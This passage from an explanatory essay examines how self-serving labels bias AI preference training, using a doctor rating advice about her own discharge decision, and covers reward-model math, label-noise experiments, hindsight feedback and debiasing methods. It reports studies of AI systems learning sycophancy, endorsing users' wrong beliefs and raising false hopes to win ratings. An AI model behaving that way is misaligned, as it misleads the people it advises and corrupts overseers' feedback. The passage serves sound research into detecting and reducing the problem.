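None of these annotation studies asked people to label whether their own acts matched their values. Wu's workers judged AI responses, Keswani and colleagues' participants judged imaginary patients, and the writers in Li and colleagues' study labeled feelings. The experiment described earlier, in which people rated how right they had been in a real conflict, comes closer, but it had no independent measure of who was right. So a hospital that wanted to train an AI system on doctors' self-labels would have to measure the error rate itself.

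## How biased self-labels affect AI training

Suppose the hospital builds an AI system that advises doctors, and trains it on their ratings of its answers. Our doctor describes the discharge and asks whether she respected the man's wishes. The system gives her an approving answer and a critical one. The approving answer is that she did, because he wanted to go home. The critical answer is that she can't know whether his wish was informed, because she never asked him to repeat the risk back to her. She picks the answer she thinks is better, and the hospital adds her choice to its preference data. Her choice is partly a self-label, because she is choosing between two judgments of her own conduct.

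### A bonus for approval

Developers usually turn choices like this into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Each response i has a score r_i, and the probability that a person prefers it to response j is

P(i preferred to j) = σ(r_i − r_j), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The logistic function σ converts a gap between two scores into a probability. A gap of 0 gives 50%, and a gap of 1 gives 73%. A developer trains the reward model by adjusting its scores until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as well as possible.

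Say the critical answer is better by the chosen reference standard, so the approving answer's true score is 0.5 lower. People with no stake in the case would then pick the approving answer σ(−0.5) = 38% of the time. The doctor does have a stake, so we add a bonus b for the answer that approves of what she did:

P(approving answer preferred) = σ(−0.5 + b)

If b is 1, the probability is σ(0.5), or 62%, so the worse answer now wins most comparisons. These numbers are invented, but the same reversal happens whenever the bonus exceeds the true gap. The bonus cancels out when both answers approve of her or both criticize her.

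The bonus is a systematic error, so more data doesn't remove it. After 10,000 such comparisons, a developer would estimate the gap at +0.5, give or take 0.02, when the true value is −0.5. The developer can't detect the error from the choices alone, because a true gap of −0.5 with a bonus of 1 produces the same choices as a true gap of +0.5 with no bonus.

Random mistakes do less harm. If people with no stake hit the wrong button 10% of the time, they pick the approving answer in 40% of comparisons instead of 38%, and it still loses. In general, when a share s of the labels flips at random, a probability p becomes

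p(1 − s) + (1 − p)s

This stays on the same side of 50% as p when s is below 50%, so random flips shrink the gap between two responses but don't reverse it.

The reward model can be distorted even if only some of the labelers are biased. If half of them give the approving answer a bonus of 1 and the other half give it none, that answer wins 62% of the time among the biased labelers and 38% among the rest. The average is 50%, so the reward model will score the two answers as equally good.

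In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) similarly argue that lasting stress could push many annotators' labels in the same direction, even if they work independently. The paper proposes a test of this hypothesis but reports no measurements, and it concerns distressing work rather than self-justification. But the mathematics is the same for any bias that pushes labels in one direction.

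A reward model's only input is text, so it can learn the bonus if the text shows approval, as in "you did right by him." The same is true of models trained on labels of actions. Suppose doctors tend to excuse discharges they made when the department was full. If the records note how full it was, a model can learn to treat crowding as a sign that a discharge matched the doctor's values. If they don't, the model can't identify which labels are too generous and will rate discharges in general a little too favorably.

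### Errors that accuracy barely shows

Wu tested how many wrong labels it takes to damage a reward model. Wu used a public dataset of 160,800 pairs of AI responses, in which annotators had marked the better response in each pair. Wu reversed 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of these labels at random, trained reward models with 86 million and 2 billion parameters on the results, and tested them on 8,552 other pairs whose labels were left unchanged.

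Wu measured the reward model's accuracy (how often it gave the higher score to the response that annotators had preferred) and its margin (how much higher that score was on average). The smaller model's margin halved when 16.3% of the labels were wrong, and the larger model's halved at 32.6%. Accuracy fell much more slowly. The table shows the results for the smaller model.

| Labels reversed | Accuracy lost (percentage points) | Test pairs on which the model's choice changed |
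|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 11% |
| 30% | 4.5 | 20% |
| 50% | 17.4 | 44% |

The formula for random flips explains most of this. If people prefer one response 90% of the time, reversing 20% of the labels at random lowers that to 74%. The score gap that fits the labels drops from 2.2 to about 1.0, but accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, and that stays the same.

Accuracy also hides changes that offset each other. With 10% of the labels reversed, the model changed its choice on 11% of the test pairs but lost only 0.9 points of accuracy. It must have gone from right to wrong on about 6% of the pairs and from wrong to right on about 5%. Some of these changes could be ordinary variation between training runs.

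A weaker margin matters when a developer uses the reward model to choose responses. Wu generated 64 responses to each of 200 prompts and used each reward model to select the highest-scoring response from larger and larger batches. The scores of the selected responses rose with batch size for every reward model, including the one trained on labels that were half wrong. But that model's selections were no better than random ones when judged by a reward model trained on the original labels, so a developer who looked only at the rising scores would have missed the problem.

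Errors on close pairs did the most damage. When Wu reversed the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins, the signal almost disappeared in both models. Reversing the 30% with the largest margins left it mostly intact. This is a problem for self-labels because a self-approval bonus affects close pairs most. A bonus of 1 raises the worse answer's chance of being preferred from 38% to 62% when the true gap is 0.5, but only from 5% to 12% when the gap is 3. The free-choice experiments are also a reason to distrust people's judgments of their closest decisions.

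However, a program created the errors in Wu's experiment by reversing labels without regard to whether a response flattered anyone, so the experiment doesn't show how often self-justification produces a wrong label. Wu's annotation study, in which 91% of swapped responses went unchallenged, doesn't show this either. The dataset also contained mistakes before Wu changed it, so these percentages describe only the errors Wu added.

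Self-justification would probably damage a reward model differently than random labeling errors do. As Wu reversed more labels at random, the reward model became less confident overall. The share of test pairs on which it was confidently right fell from 39% to almost zero, but it did not become confidently wrong more often. Labels that all lean toward approval could make a model confidently wrong, because they give it a consistent pattern to learn.

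Such a model might also pass its accuracy test. Wu tested on labels that the experiment had not altered, but a hospital with only self-labels would have to test on self-labels with the same bias. In the example above, a reward model that always scores the approving answer higher would match 62% of the doctor's choices, while one that correctly scores the critical answer higher would match 38%, so the hospital would reject the correct model as less accurate.

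### From the reward model to the finished system

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyzed what happens when a developer trains a language model on a biased reward. They use "sycophancy" to mean endorsing a user's false belief. In the standard setup, the developer maximizes the reward but penalizes the model for moving too far from its starting point. The ideal solution multiplies the original probability of each response by e^(βr), where r is the response's reward and β is how strongly training favors reward over staying close to the original model, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

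If every approving answer scores g higher than every critical one, training multiplies the odds of an approving answer by e^(βg). Suppose the advice system initially approves of discharges like our doctor's half the time.

| Labels used for training | Learned gap | Approves after gentle training (β = 1) | Approves after strong training (β = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No self-approval bonus | −0.5 | 38% | 12% |
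| Bonus of 1 | +0.5 | 62% | 88% |

Strong training on unbiased labels would nearly eliminate the unwarranted approval. The same training on the doctors' own choices makes unwarranted approval the model's usual answer, even though each doctor leans toward approval only 62% of the time. Shapira and colleagues also show that the size of the shift depends on the starting model. If that model almost never approves of such discharges, training has little approval to amplify.

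The system could also learn to agree with whoever is asking, without learning that any particular kind of conduct is good. If the doctor and a nurse argued about the discharge and each asked the system who was right, each would tend to reward the answer that took their side, and agreeing with the person asking is the simplest pattern in those ratings.

People can prefer approval in most comparisons without producing a reward that favors it on average, because the average reward depends on the average log-odds, which gives lopsided results more weight. For example, suppose ten approving answers are each compared many times with the same critical one. Nine of them win 60% of the time, for log-odds of +0.41 each. The tenth is such blatant flattery that it wins only 1% of the time, for log-odds of −4.6. The average is about −0.1, slightly against approval. Gentle training would then reduce approval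 overall, but harder training could increase it again by favoring the nine subtler answers.

To see how common biased rewards are, Shapira and colleagues used factual questions in which the user suggests or insists on a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreement earned the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. Picking the highest-scoring response from larger batches made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the rest, as the theory predicts. Reward models therefore often scored corrections higher, at least on factual questions. The experiments did not test judgments about whether a user behaved well, which are harder to check.

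Shapira and colleagues also conjecture, but did not test, that the bias is worst when the person who writes a prompt also labels the responses. A user who holds a mistaken belief will tend to prefer answers consistent with it, while an independent labeler may not hold that belief. If they are right about factual beliefs, the effect should be at least as strong for users' beliefs about their own conduct, because users also have a self-image to protect.

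Having an AI judge assign the labels would remove that personal stake, but the judge may change its labels under pressure from someone who has one. Wu had language models choose between two responses, then told them the other was much better and they should reconsider. Of the thirteen models with usable results, the median model switched 91% of the time. Newer models may switch less often.

One possible correction subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever a response agrees with a false belief. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that stops training from making sycophancy more common. In our example it is 0.5, which cancels the learned gap and leaves the system approving half the time, as it did at the start. Unbiased labels would have lowered that to 12%, so the penalty prevents the harm but doesn't recover the lost benefit. Applying the penalty also requires knowing when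 the user is wrong, and for a doctor's past conduct, the labels were supposed to provide that information.

### When an AI takes the user's side

No one seems to have measured the self-approval bonus directly. The live-chat experiment by Cheng and colleagues, in which 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own, allows a rough estimate of the net preference for approval. Participants rated the endorsing model's responses 0.46 points higher in quality on a seven-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.27 to 0.66). With 400 people in each group, that interval implies a standard deviation of about 1.4 points for individual ratings. A randomly chosen rating of the endorsing model would then be higher than a randomly chosen rating of the other model about 59% of the time, which corresponds to a Bradley-Terry gap of about 0.4.

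This gap combines the bonus with any real difference in quality. The bonus must be larger than 0.4 if the critical responses were better, but could be smaller or even zero if the endorsing responses were better.

The design makes it hard to tell which. Cheng and colleagues instructed one model to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and morally unacceptable, whatever the user had done. The researchers asked participants for conflicts that resembled four deliberately ambiguous situations, such as excluding someone or getting involved in someone else's business, and no outsider judged the participants' own cases. Some participants had probably behaved well and had good reason to give a low rating to a model that condemned them.

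Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral condition, and report that people often took neutral replies as approval. The experiments in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) included a neutral AI, which presented several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. The paper's stated reason for including it is that affirming people and challenging them may have separate effects.

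The final version of Cheng and colleagues' paper, which *Science* published in March 2026, adds a third experiment. In two of the three experiments, 1,605 people imagined being someone an online community had judged to be in the wrong, and read a single reply that was either endorsing or critical. The table compares the effects of the two kinds of reply on seven-point scales.

| Experiment | Feeling in the right | Willingness to make amends | Rated quality of the response |
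|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, style of reply varied | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.64 |
| Imagined conflict, source of reply varied | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.90 |
| Own conflict, live chat | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.46 |

The imagined conflicts are better evidence that people reward undeserved approval, because outsiders had judged the conduct wrong, but the participants had not done it themselves. The effects were smaller in the live chats, perhaps because people had already formed a view of actual events in their lives.

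People also seem unable to discount this kind of approval. When participants thought a reply came from an AI rather than a human, they rated its quality lower, but it changed their sense of being right just as much. They described the endorsing model as objective or fair about as often as the critical one. A doctor who mistakes flattery for a fair assessment has no reason to adjust her label.

Biased self-labels could create a feedback loop. When an advice system endorses a doctor's conduct, she becomes surer that she was right, so she labels the conduct more favorably and rates the system higher. Training on those ratings then makes the next version more approving. Cheng and colleagues warn of a similar loop, but they did not train any models on their participants' ratings, so the strength of the loop is unknown.

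Newer work suggests that the preference for approval has limits. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini different instructions about how agreeable to be and tested it on standard benchmarks. The table leaves out a mildly agreeable version.

| Instructions | Agreed with the user's stated view | Accuracy on factual questions after repeated pushback |
|---|---|---|
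| Put accuracy before agreement | 54.8% | 81.9% |
| None | 71.7% | 59.6% |
| Put agreement before accuracy | 89.5% | 8.7% |

They then had 200 people discuss policies such as a four-day workweek with one of the versions, and had 198 others use one to get feedback on emails they had drafted. Users rated the accuracy-first version as less respectful and less satisfying than the others, but did not rate the agreeable versions significantly higher than the ordinary one.

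Users may therefore lower their ratings for disagreement more than they raise them for extra flattery. If so, an ordinary model already gets most of the ratings boost that flattery can provide, and training on user ratings would mainly make it hard for the model to become more candid. But with only about 50 people per version in each study, Naveed and Fain could easily have missed a modest preference for more flattery. Their participants were also defending opinions and drafts. Someone who learns that her email is unclear has less to feel guilty about than a doctor who learns that her patient didn't understand his risk.

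### Asking for feedback after the result

A user who rates advice immediately has to guess how it will turn out, and the advice itself can influence her guess. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, argue that this rewards AI systems for raising false hopes. A shopper who hears that a television has the resolution she needs will be pleased with the advice until she plugs the television in. Their alternative, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, shows people a likely outcome before asking for feedback:

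1. A user asks the AI system for advice, such as which of three televisions has 8K resolution.
2. The user decides what to do.
3. A language model simulates what happens next. It works from the facts about the product and ignores what the AI system said about it.
4. An evaluator sees the simulated outcome and then judges which of two conversations was better.
5. The developer trains the AI system on these judgments in the usual way.

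Because the outcome in step 3 doesn't depend on the system's claims, the system gains nothing by exaggerating. Liang and colleagues first tested this with language models playing both the shopper and the evaluator. They scored the benefit to the shopper as −1 if the product lacked the required feature, 0 if the shopper bought nothing, and up to 1 for the cheapest suitable product. In one set of runs, training on immediate feedback produced an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but an average benefit of −0.71. Training with hindsight lowered satisfaction to 0.41 and raised the benefit to 0.18. The simulation didn't have to be very good, since the benefit was still 0.12 when a much smaller model simulated the outcomes.

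Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people online and had each shop with one of two chatbots, one trained on immediate feedback and the other on hindsight feedback. Participants asked about features and prices, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

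| Average result | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the result | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Benefit to the shopper (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People liked the two chatbots about equally when a company would normally ask for a rating, although one was leaving them worse off than if they had bought nothing. The study was fairly artificial, since it used ten scenarios with prewritten replies and the researchers assigned the features participants shopped for. But the difference in benefit was large, and the benefit score didn't depend on anyone's opinion.

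Hindsight corrects the errors of people who were misled, but it probably doesn't remove the self-approval bonus. The shoppers were rating a chatbot, and those who bought the wrong television could blame the chatbot for it. A doctor labeling her own discharge would have to blame herself. Liang and colleagues also prove that an evaluator's choices approach the ideal ones as she sees more of the future. If she sees N steps of it, what remains hidden can shift the comparison by at most

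γ^(N+1) × R / (1 − γ)

where R is the range of possible rewards per step and γ, a number below 1, is how much each step counts relative to the one before. With R = 1 and γ = 0.9, this limit is 9 when she sees nothing beyond the present and about 0.05 when she sees 50 steps. But the proof assumes that her choices depend only on how well things went, apart from random error. In the terms used above, it assumes that b is zero.

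People also see only the result of the option they chose. In one failure that Liang and colleagues report, a shopper wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The hindsight-trained chatbot recommended a $950 model as the only suitable one, though another with the same feature cost $770. The shopper would have been satisfied and never known about the cheaper one.

### When to wait

The shopping study involved no luck, because the television either had 8K resolution when the shopper bought it or it didn't. Learning the result could only make her rating more accurate. A heart attack in the second week, however, is mostly luck. If the hospital waited a month before asking the doctor for her label, it would expose her answer to outcome bias and hindsight bias and learn little from the delay. In the earlier example of 1,000 discharges, judging each one by its result produced 204 wrong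 labels, four more than labeling every discharge careful without looking would have produced.

Delayed feedback also makes it harder to work out what caused a result. In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, Parakh and Feigh (2026) had people play a naval strategy game with two AI advisers, one for attack and one for defense. Once a minute, for up to seven minutes, players divided a small fleet of aircraft between the two tasks. Players changed their strategy more after a bad game than after a good one, but they often changed decisions that had little to do with the failure, and they tended to blame one of the advisers.

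Parakh and Feigh analyzed only 26 players and inferred much of this from how people played the next game. But these players were responding to the results of their own decisions, which is rare in this research. A discharge also involves several decisions and people, and after a month the doctor may be no better at telling which decision mattered.

Whether to wait for the result before collecting a label depends on what the result can reveal. Being misled is the greater concern when the person was wrong about facts already settled at the time of the act. A phone call the next morning might reveal that the man thought 2% meant he was safe. He misunderstood before he left the building, so the doctor should consider this when she labels the discharge. She could not have done so if she had labeled it the evening before the call. Luck is the greater concern when the result depends mainly on chance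 events after the act, as a heart attack does. The hospital could therefore make the call, ask the doctor for the label the same day, and exclude the patient's later health from the assessment.

When a value is about results, such as keeping patients from harm, a hospital has to wait for the results before it collects labels. Some of those labels would then reflect luck, and a model trained on only a few of them could learn to treat luck as skill.

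Simulation might show consequences without tying the label to one patient's luck. The doctor could see what happens to 100 simulated patients like this one, two of whom have a serious cardiac event. That would correct her if an AI system had told her the risk was negligible, and no single heart attack would dominate her judgment. Liang and colleagues tested their method on products with fixed features, not on risky decisions, so we don't know whether people would judge a spread of outcomes fairly. The simulated risk would also have to be accurate, which is easier for chest pain, where researchers have followed thousands of patients, than for most personal choices.

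## Measuring and reducing the bias

A hospital that wants to train an AI system on its doctors' self-labels needs to know how often the labels are wrong and in which direction. No one seems to have measured this for value-alignment labels, but researchers could do so by combining parts of the experiments described so far.

### A study that separates the errors

In a hypothetical study, 900 people each advise a stranger online. Before they start, they rate how important it is that people understand their options before choosing, and write down what an adviser would have to explain. (Carlson and colleagues also had participants state a standard before dividing any money.) Each adviser then chats with a partner who has to pick one of two lottery tickets. Both tickets win half the time, but one pays $10 today and the other pays $15 in two months. Only the adviser knows this. She can explain the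 difference, or skip the explanation and earn a bonus for finishing early. The partner picks a ticket, a computer draws the result, and the adviser labels whether her advice matched the value she stated.

The computer saves the whole chat, so the researchers can check whether the adviser explained what she had said an adviser should explain. Each adviser also labels several other people's chats after seeing those people's stated values. The researchers randomly assign these outside labelers to read that the partner won the draw, that he lost it, or nothing about the result. Van Sassen and colleagues similarly varied their medical cases by changing only the final sentence.

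| Labels to compare | What the difference measures |
|---|---|
| Actors and outsiders with the same chat log, before anyone knows the draw | Leniency toward oneself |
| Outsiders who read that the partner won and outsiders who read that he lost | Outcome bias in outside labels |
| Actors whose partner won and actors whose partner lost | Outcome bias in self-labels |
| Actors who have the log and actors who label from memory a week later | Errors of memory |

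Leniency needs one adjustment, because an adviser who rates herself generously may be generous to everyone. Suppose she gives her own advice 6 out of 7, and outsiders give it 4.5 on average. She also gives other people's chats an average of 5.0, while other outsiders give those same chats 4.6. Her leniency toward herself is

(6.0 − 4.5) − (5.0 − 4.6) = 1.1 points

A single person's score would be noisy, so the researchers would average the scores of all the advisers. Everyone labels the same kinds of acts, which avoids the weakness in Valdesolo and DeSteno's comparison, where only people who had taken the easy task rated themselves for it. An adviser may still know things that aren't in the log, such as that she meant to explain the tickets but lost track of time. The form should therefore ask what she did rather than what she intended.

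Outcome bias is easy to isolate among outsiders because they read logs that are identical except for the result. Each log lists the odds as 50%, and the researchers can ask them afterward what the odds were. If they remember 50% and still give lower labels after a loss, hindsight bias isn't the reason.

### Why the actor's own result has to be random

A researcher can show outsiders any outcome, but she can't give the doctor's patient a heart attack, and it would be cruel to tell the doctor falsely that the patient had one. Comparing doctors whose patients did well with doctors whose patients did badly can also be misleading, because careless decisions lead to more bad results. In the earlier example of 1,000 discharges, 57% of those followed by a cardiac event were careful, compared with 81% of the others. Even perfectly accurate self-labels would therefore differ by 24 percentage points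 between the two groups, and a researcher could mistake this difference for outcome bias.

Nothing the adviser says can change the chance of winning the lottery, so advisers whose partners lost will have given about as good advice, on average, as advisers whose partners won. Any difference between their labels therefore comes from the result. *The Effect of Outcome Information on the Evaluation and Recall* (Jones, Yurak and Frisch, 1997) is a precedent for studying how people evaluate their own decisions once they know the outcome.

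Even odds also reduce the number of advisers the study needs. If a third of the 900 advisers label their advice before the draw and the rest afterward, about 300 will label after a win and 300 after a loss. With a 2% chance of losing, only about 12 of those 600 would have lost. As a rule of thumb, detecting a difference of d standard deviations four times out of five takes about 16/d² people per group, or 256 for d = 0.25. That is roughly the effect Baron and Hershey found among students who rejected judging decisions by their results. If 30% of advisers break their own standard, however, each group would contain only about 90 violations, enough to detect an effect of about 0.4 standard deviations.

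The same study can test whether acting changes people's values. If advisers who first rated understanding at 6 out of 7 skip the explanation and later rate understanding lower, they may have adjusted the value to fit what they did, or the 6 may have overstated how much they cared. Chen and Risen's solution works here too. Half of the advisers rate the value, act, and rate it again, while the other half give both ratings before they act. If the ratings fall by 0.8 points in the first group and 0.5 in the second, rationalization accounts for only about 0.3 points, because the act can't have caused a drop that came before it.

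A lottery has low stakes, and people may excuse themselves more, or less, when a patient's life is involved. A hospital could run most of the study with real discharges, using recordings of the conversations as the record, and use the lottery only to compare actors with different results.

### Correcting the share of aligned acts

Once researchers have checked some acts against the reference standard, they know two rates: how often actors call value-keeping acts aligned, and how often they call value-breaking acts aligned. Say these are 92% and 60%, and that actors give the "aligned" label to 84% of all their acts. If θ is the true share of acts that kept the value, then

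0.84 = 0.92θ + 0.60(1 − θ)

and solving for θ gives

θ = (0.84 − 0.60) / (0.92 − 0.60) = 0.24 / 0.32 = 75%

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces this formula to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 to estimate how common a condition is using an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI systems that grade other systems' answers. For 1,000 self-labels, the formula implies the following.

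| | Labeled aligned | Labeled not aligned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept the value | 690 | 60 | 750 |
| Broke the value | 150 | 100 | 250 |
| Total | 840 | 160 | 1,000 |

The formula corrects the total but doesn't identify which of the 840 acts labeled aligned are the 150 violations, so a developer who trains on individual labels still trains on those mistakes. The correction can also raise the estimate. At these error rates, the raw labels would understate the true share of aligned acts if it were above 88%, because people would then mislabel more aligned acts as violations than violations as aligned.

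Because the denominator is only 0.32, an error of one percentage point in the 84% becomes an error of about three points in the corrected figure. The two rates are also uncertain. If researchers estimated them from 100 acts of each kind, the 95% interval around 75% would run from about 59% to 91%, which includes the uncorrected 84%. Narrowing the interval to 70% to 80% would take about 1,700 checked acts, even with an unlimited number of self-labels.

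The calculation also assumes that the reference standard is right, and that people make mistakes at the same rates on the checked acts as on the rest. A hospital that checked only discharges that led to complaints could easily violate the second assumption. Lee and colleagues show that the formula still works when the proportion of good and bad acts differs between the two groups, provided that the chance of a mistake depends only on whether the act was truly good or bad.

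Researchers don't always have the data to test this. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the formula to estimate how often two reviewers of a scientific paper make similar points. None of the checked pairs had two human reviewers, so the estimate for such pairs had to rely on the assumption that the classifier's error rates carried over to them. The paper describes this assumption as plausible but untested.

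### When people make mistakes at different rates

If some doctors excuse themselves more than others, the formula can still give the right overall share, as long as the checked acts are a random sample from all the doctors. But comparisons between doctors can be wrong. Suppose doctors at two hospitals both recognize 92% of the discharges that kept their value, but those at the first excuse 60% of their violations and those at the second only 40%. If the researchers check labels only at the first hospital and use its rates for both, they will overstate the share of violations at the second.

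| | First hospital | Second hospital | Second minus first |
|---|---|---|---|
| True share aligned | 70% | 75% | +5 points |
| Share the doctors label aligned | 82% | 79% | −3 points |
| Share after correction | 70% | 59% | −11 points |

The second hospital is better, but its doctors' honesty makes it look slightly worse. The correction makes it look worse still, increasing the error in the comparison from about 8 points to about 16. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) demonstrates this problem with AI judges. In simulations where the difference between a judge's two rates was 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other, a shared correction made the comparison more biased than the raw scores did. In a test with real biology questions, a shared correction identified the wrong model as more accurate, with high confidence.

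Fiedler recommends measuring the two rates separately for each model before relying on a shared correction. Self-labels need the same precaution, since guilt, power and mood all seem to affect how strictly people judge themselves. A hospital comparing junior and senior doctors, for example, would have to check acts from both groups. It will rarely have enough checked acts to correct an individual doctor's labels.

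### Remedies that researchers have tested

Collecting better labels is much more effective than correcting a total. Kneer and Skoczeń's *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias* has the most useful tests of ways to reduce outcome effects. It reports ten preregistered experiments with 2,043 people. In one story, a strawberry farmer spends her flood-protection budget on new kitchens for her workers. Either the river stays low, or a flood kills a worker and his two children. In another, a man speeds through an intersection on a normally deserted highway and either meets no one or injures another driver. The table shows how much the bad ending raised blame, in standard deviations.

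| What participants got besides the ending | Farmer | Driver |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| A request to estimate the risk before reading the ending | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| Both possible endings, and which one happened | 0.48 | Not significant |
| An expert's statement of what the risk had been | 0.38 | 0.40 |

Estimating a risk in advance did not significantly reduce participants' errors. Giving participants an expert's figure worked better. When they read that the flood had had a 5% chance, their ratings of the risk no longer depended significantly on the ending, although more than half still put it above 5%. The hospital should therefore print the doctor's original 2% estimate on the labeling form instead of relying on her memory.

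She should also record her reasons, including those against discharge, because a one-sided list could persuade her as essays persuaded the students in the multilab experiment. This takes a few minutes per patient and perhaps makes her less candid. If she expects a reviewer to read the note, she may write it to protect herself, and she is unlikely to write "the department is full". The note also can't help if she had already rationalized the choice when she wrote it. People in these experiments judged a farmer or a driver, so how much the doctor's own figure would steady her label is still unknown.

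Several remedies ask people to consider the opposite result, because people who know one result find it hard to imagine another. Giving participants both endings reduced blame about as well as the expert did, and the ending no longer had a significant effect on their risk estimates in either story. The remedy is easy to apply, since the form could describe the discharge with a good ending and a bad one before asking for the label.

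Asking people to think up alternatives themselves is riskier. In *When Debiasing Backfires*, Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker used Fischhoff's passage about the British and the Gurkhas. In their second experiment, 79 students estimated how likely one side was to win. All except a control group had read that this side won, and some of these readers had to list two or ten ways the other side could have won before estimating.

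| What students did | Average estimate for the reported winner |
|---|---|
| Read no result | 48% |
| Read the result, listed nothing | 58% |
| Read the result, listed two alternatives | 54% |
| Read the result, listed ten alternatives | 68% |

Listing ten alternatives doubled the bias. Students found this hard, and Sanna and colleagues argue that the students took the difficulty as a sign that the war could hardly have gone differently. Listing two alternatives reduced the bias slightly, but the reduction was too small to distinguish from chance. The alternatives may not have to be opposites. In experiments, Hirt and Markman found that explaining any plausible alternative outcome made people's judgments less biased. Roese and Vohs similarly recommend considering other causes that could explain the result.

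The trial closest to self-labeling found little benefit. *"Consider-the-Opposite" Debiasing to Improve Self-Assessment Accuracy in Anesthesiology Trainees* (2025) had resident doctors rate their own skills, do an exercise in considering the opposite, and rate themselves again. The accuracy of their technical ratings barely changed (1.0%, 95% confidence interval −7.5% to 10.0%). Ratings of communication and leadership became 5.6% more accurate, which was below the researchers' threshold for a meaningful effect. No comparison group repeated the ratings without the exercise, and rating one's skills differs from labeling one act. Still, a remedy that reduces errors in judging other people's results may do little to improve self-assessment.

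A hospital cannot rely on doctors to say whether a debiasing exercise helped them. *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias* (O'Sullivan and Schofield, 2019) reports a randomized trial in which doctors worked through a simulated case with or without such an exercise. The doctors believed the exercise was effective, but it did not improve their diagnoses.

Hiding the outcome of a case keeps people from giving it too much weight. Telling people to ignore the outcome is not enough, since Baron and Hershey's students judged by results even when they thought they shouldn't. Plaum and colleagues tested hiding the outcome directly for labels given by outsiders, by including a group that wasn't told the ending. In the abdominal pain case, hiding a bad ending nearly doubled approval of the care.

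Hiding the result can also keep it from biasing the facts that go into a label. *The HEART score in predicting major adverse cardiac events*, a protocol for a systematic review, warns that a researcher scoring old charts might call a patient's history "highly suspicious" because she knows he later had a cardiac event. That would make the score look better at predicting such events than it is. The protocol gives a reason to hide results but doesn't test whether hiding them helps. An outsider reading our doctor's chart could be biased in the same way.

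Outside reviewers can judge a doctor's decision from a chart with the outcome removed. The doctor herself will usually learn what happened to her patient, so the hospital has to ask for her label before she does. An early label misses whatever the outcome would have revealed about facts already settled at the time, a problem that Liang and colleagues' hindsight simulation addresses. Hiding the outcome also does not reduce leniency, rationalization or most errors of memory.

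### Structured questions and second judges

Researchers have studied these two remedies mainly by checking whether reviewers agree with each other. Agreement is useful, but reviewers who share a bias can agree and still be wrong.

A structured form replaces "Did this match your value?" with narrower questions, such as "Did you tell the patient his risk?", "Did he repeat it back?" and "Did you offer him a bed?" The doctor would answer these before giving an overall label, which makes it harder for her to redescribe the evening as respect for autonomy. The form could also ask separately whether she had little choice and whether she regrets the result, so that she doesn't have to use the label to excuse herself or express regret.

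Structured forms alone don't make judgments consistent. In *Peer review of the quality of care*, reviewers used them to judge both how clinicians had managed patients and how the patients had fared. Five of the patient outcome measures had a reliability above 0.40, where 1 is perfect, but none of the management measures did. Reviewers had trouble telling well-managed cases from badly managed ones, and their ratings also varied with their own habits and profession (physician or nurse practitioner). These forms still asked for judgments of quality. Questions about facts, such as whether the patient repeated the risk back, should be easier to answer consistently, but that needs to be tested. A form is also less flexible, because someone has to decide in advance which facts the value depends on, and a good conversation may not fit the form.

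Wu recommends other changes to how developers ask for preferences, such as having people state their criteria before they answer, recording how confident they are, and comparing responses repeatedly to catch inconsistencies. Wu did not test any of these.

A second judge who took no part in the case has no conduct of her own to defend. She should give her label before seeing the doctor's or discussing the case, since otherwise she may adopt the doctor's account. She should also come from a different hospital. Ryder, Carey and colleagues (2022), in *Is There a Relationship Between Facility Peer Review Findings and Quality*, studied hospitals for American veterans and found that peer reviewers' findings were unrelated to measures of a hospital's quality but strongly related to the same hospital's findings a year earlier. This suggests that each hospital's reviewers have their own habits.

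Training the judges may help less than hoped. The physicians in Forster and colleagues' study had all received standardized training but still disagreed widely. Lea and colleagues concluded that a patient's outcome swayed safety experts less than other people, but the evidence was thin.

Using second judges also takes a lot of time. If reading a chart takes ten minutes, two judges who each read the charts for 1,000 discharges would need about 333 hours in total. Judging a random 200 would take about 67 hours and could still reveal a gap between self-labels and outside labels. But the hospital shouldn't treat the outside labels as the truth in the correction formula, because the formula would count every mistake by the judges as a mistake by the doctor.

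### Remedies that are only recommendations

A doctor who expects punishment for answering "no" when asked whether she acted on her values has a reason to answer "yes," whatever she believes. Removing the penalty removes that reason and might also reduce honest errors, since Galeotti and colleagues found some evidence that cheaters misremember more when they have a moral decision ahead of them. Nobody seems to have tested whether removing the penalty makes self-labels more accurate.

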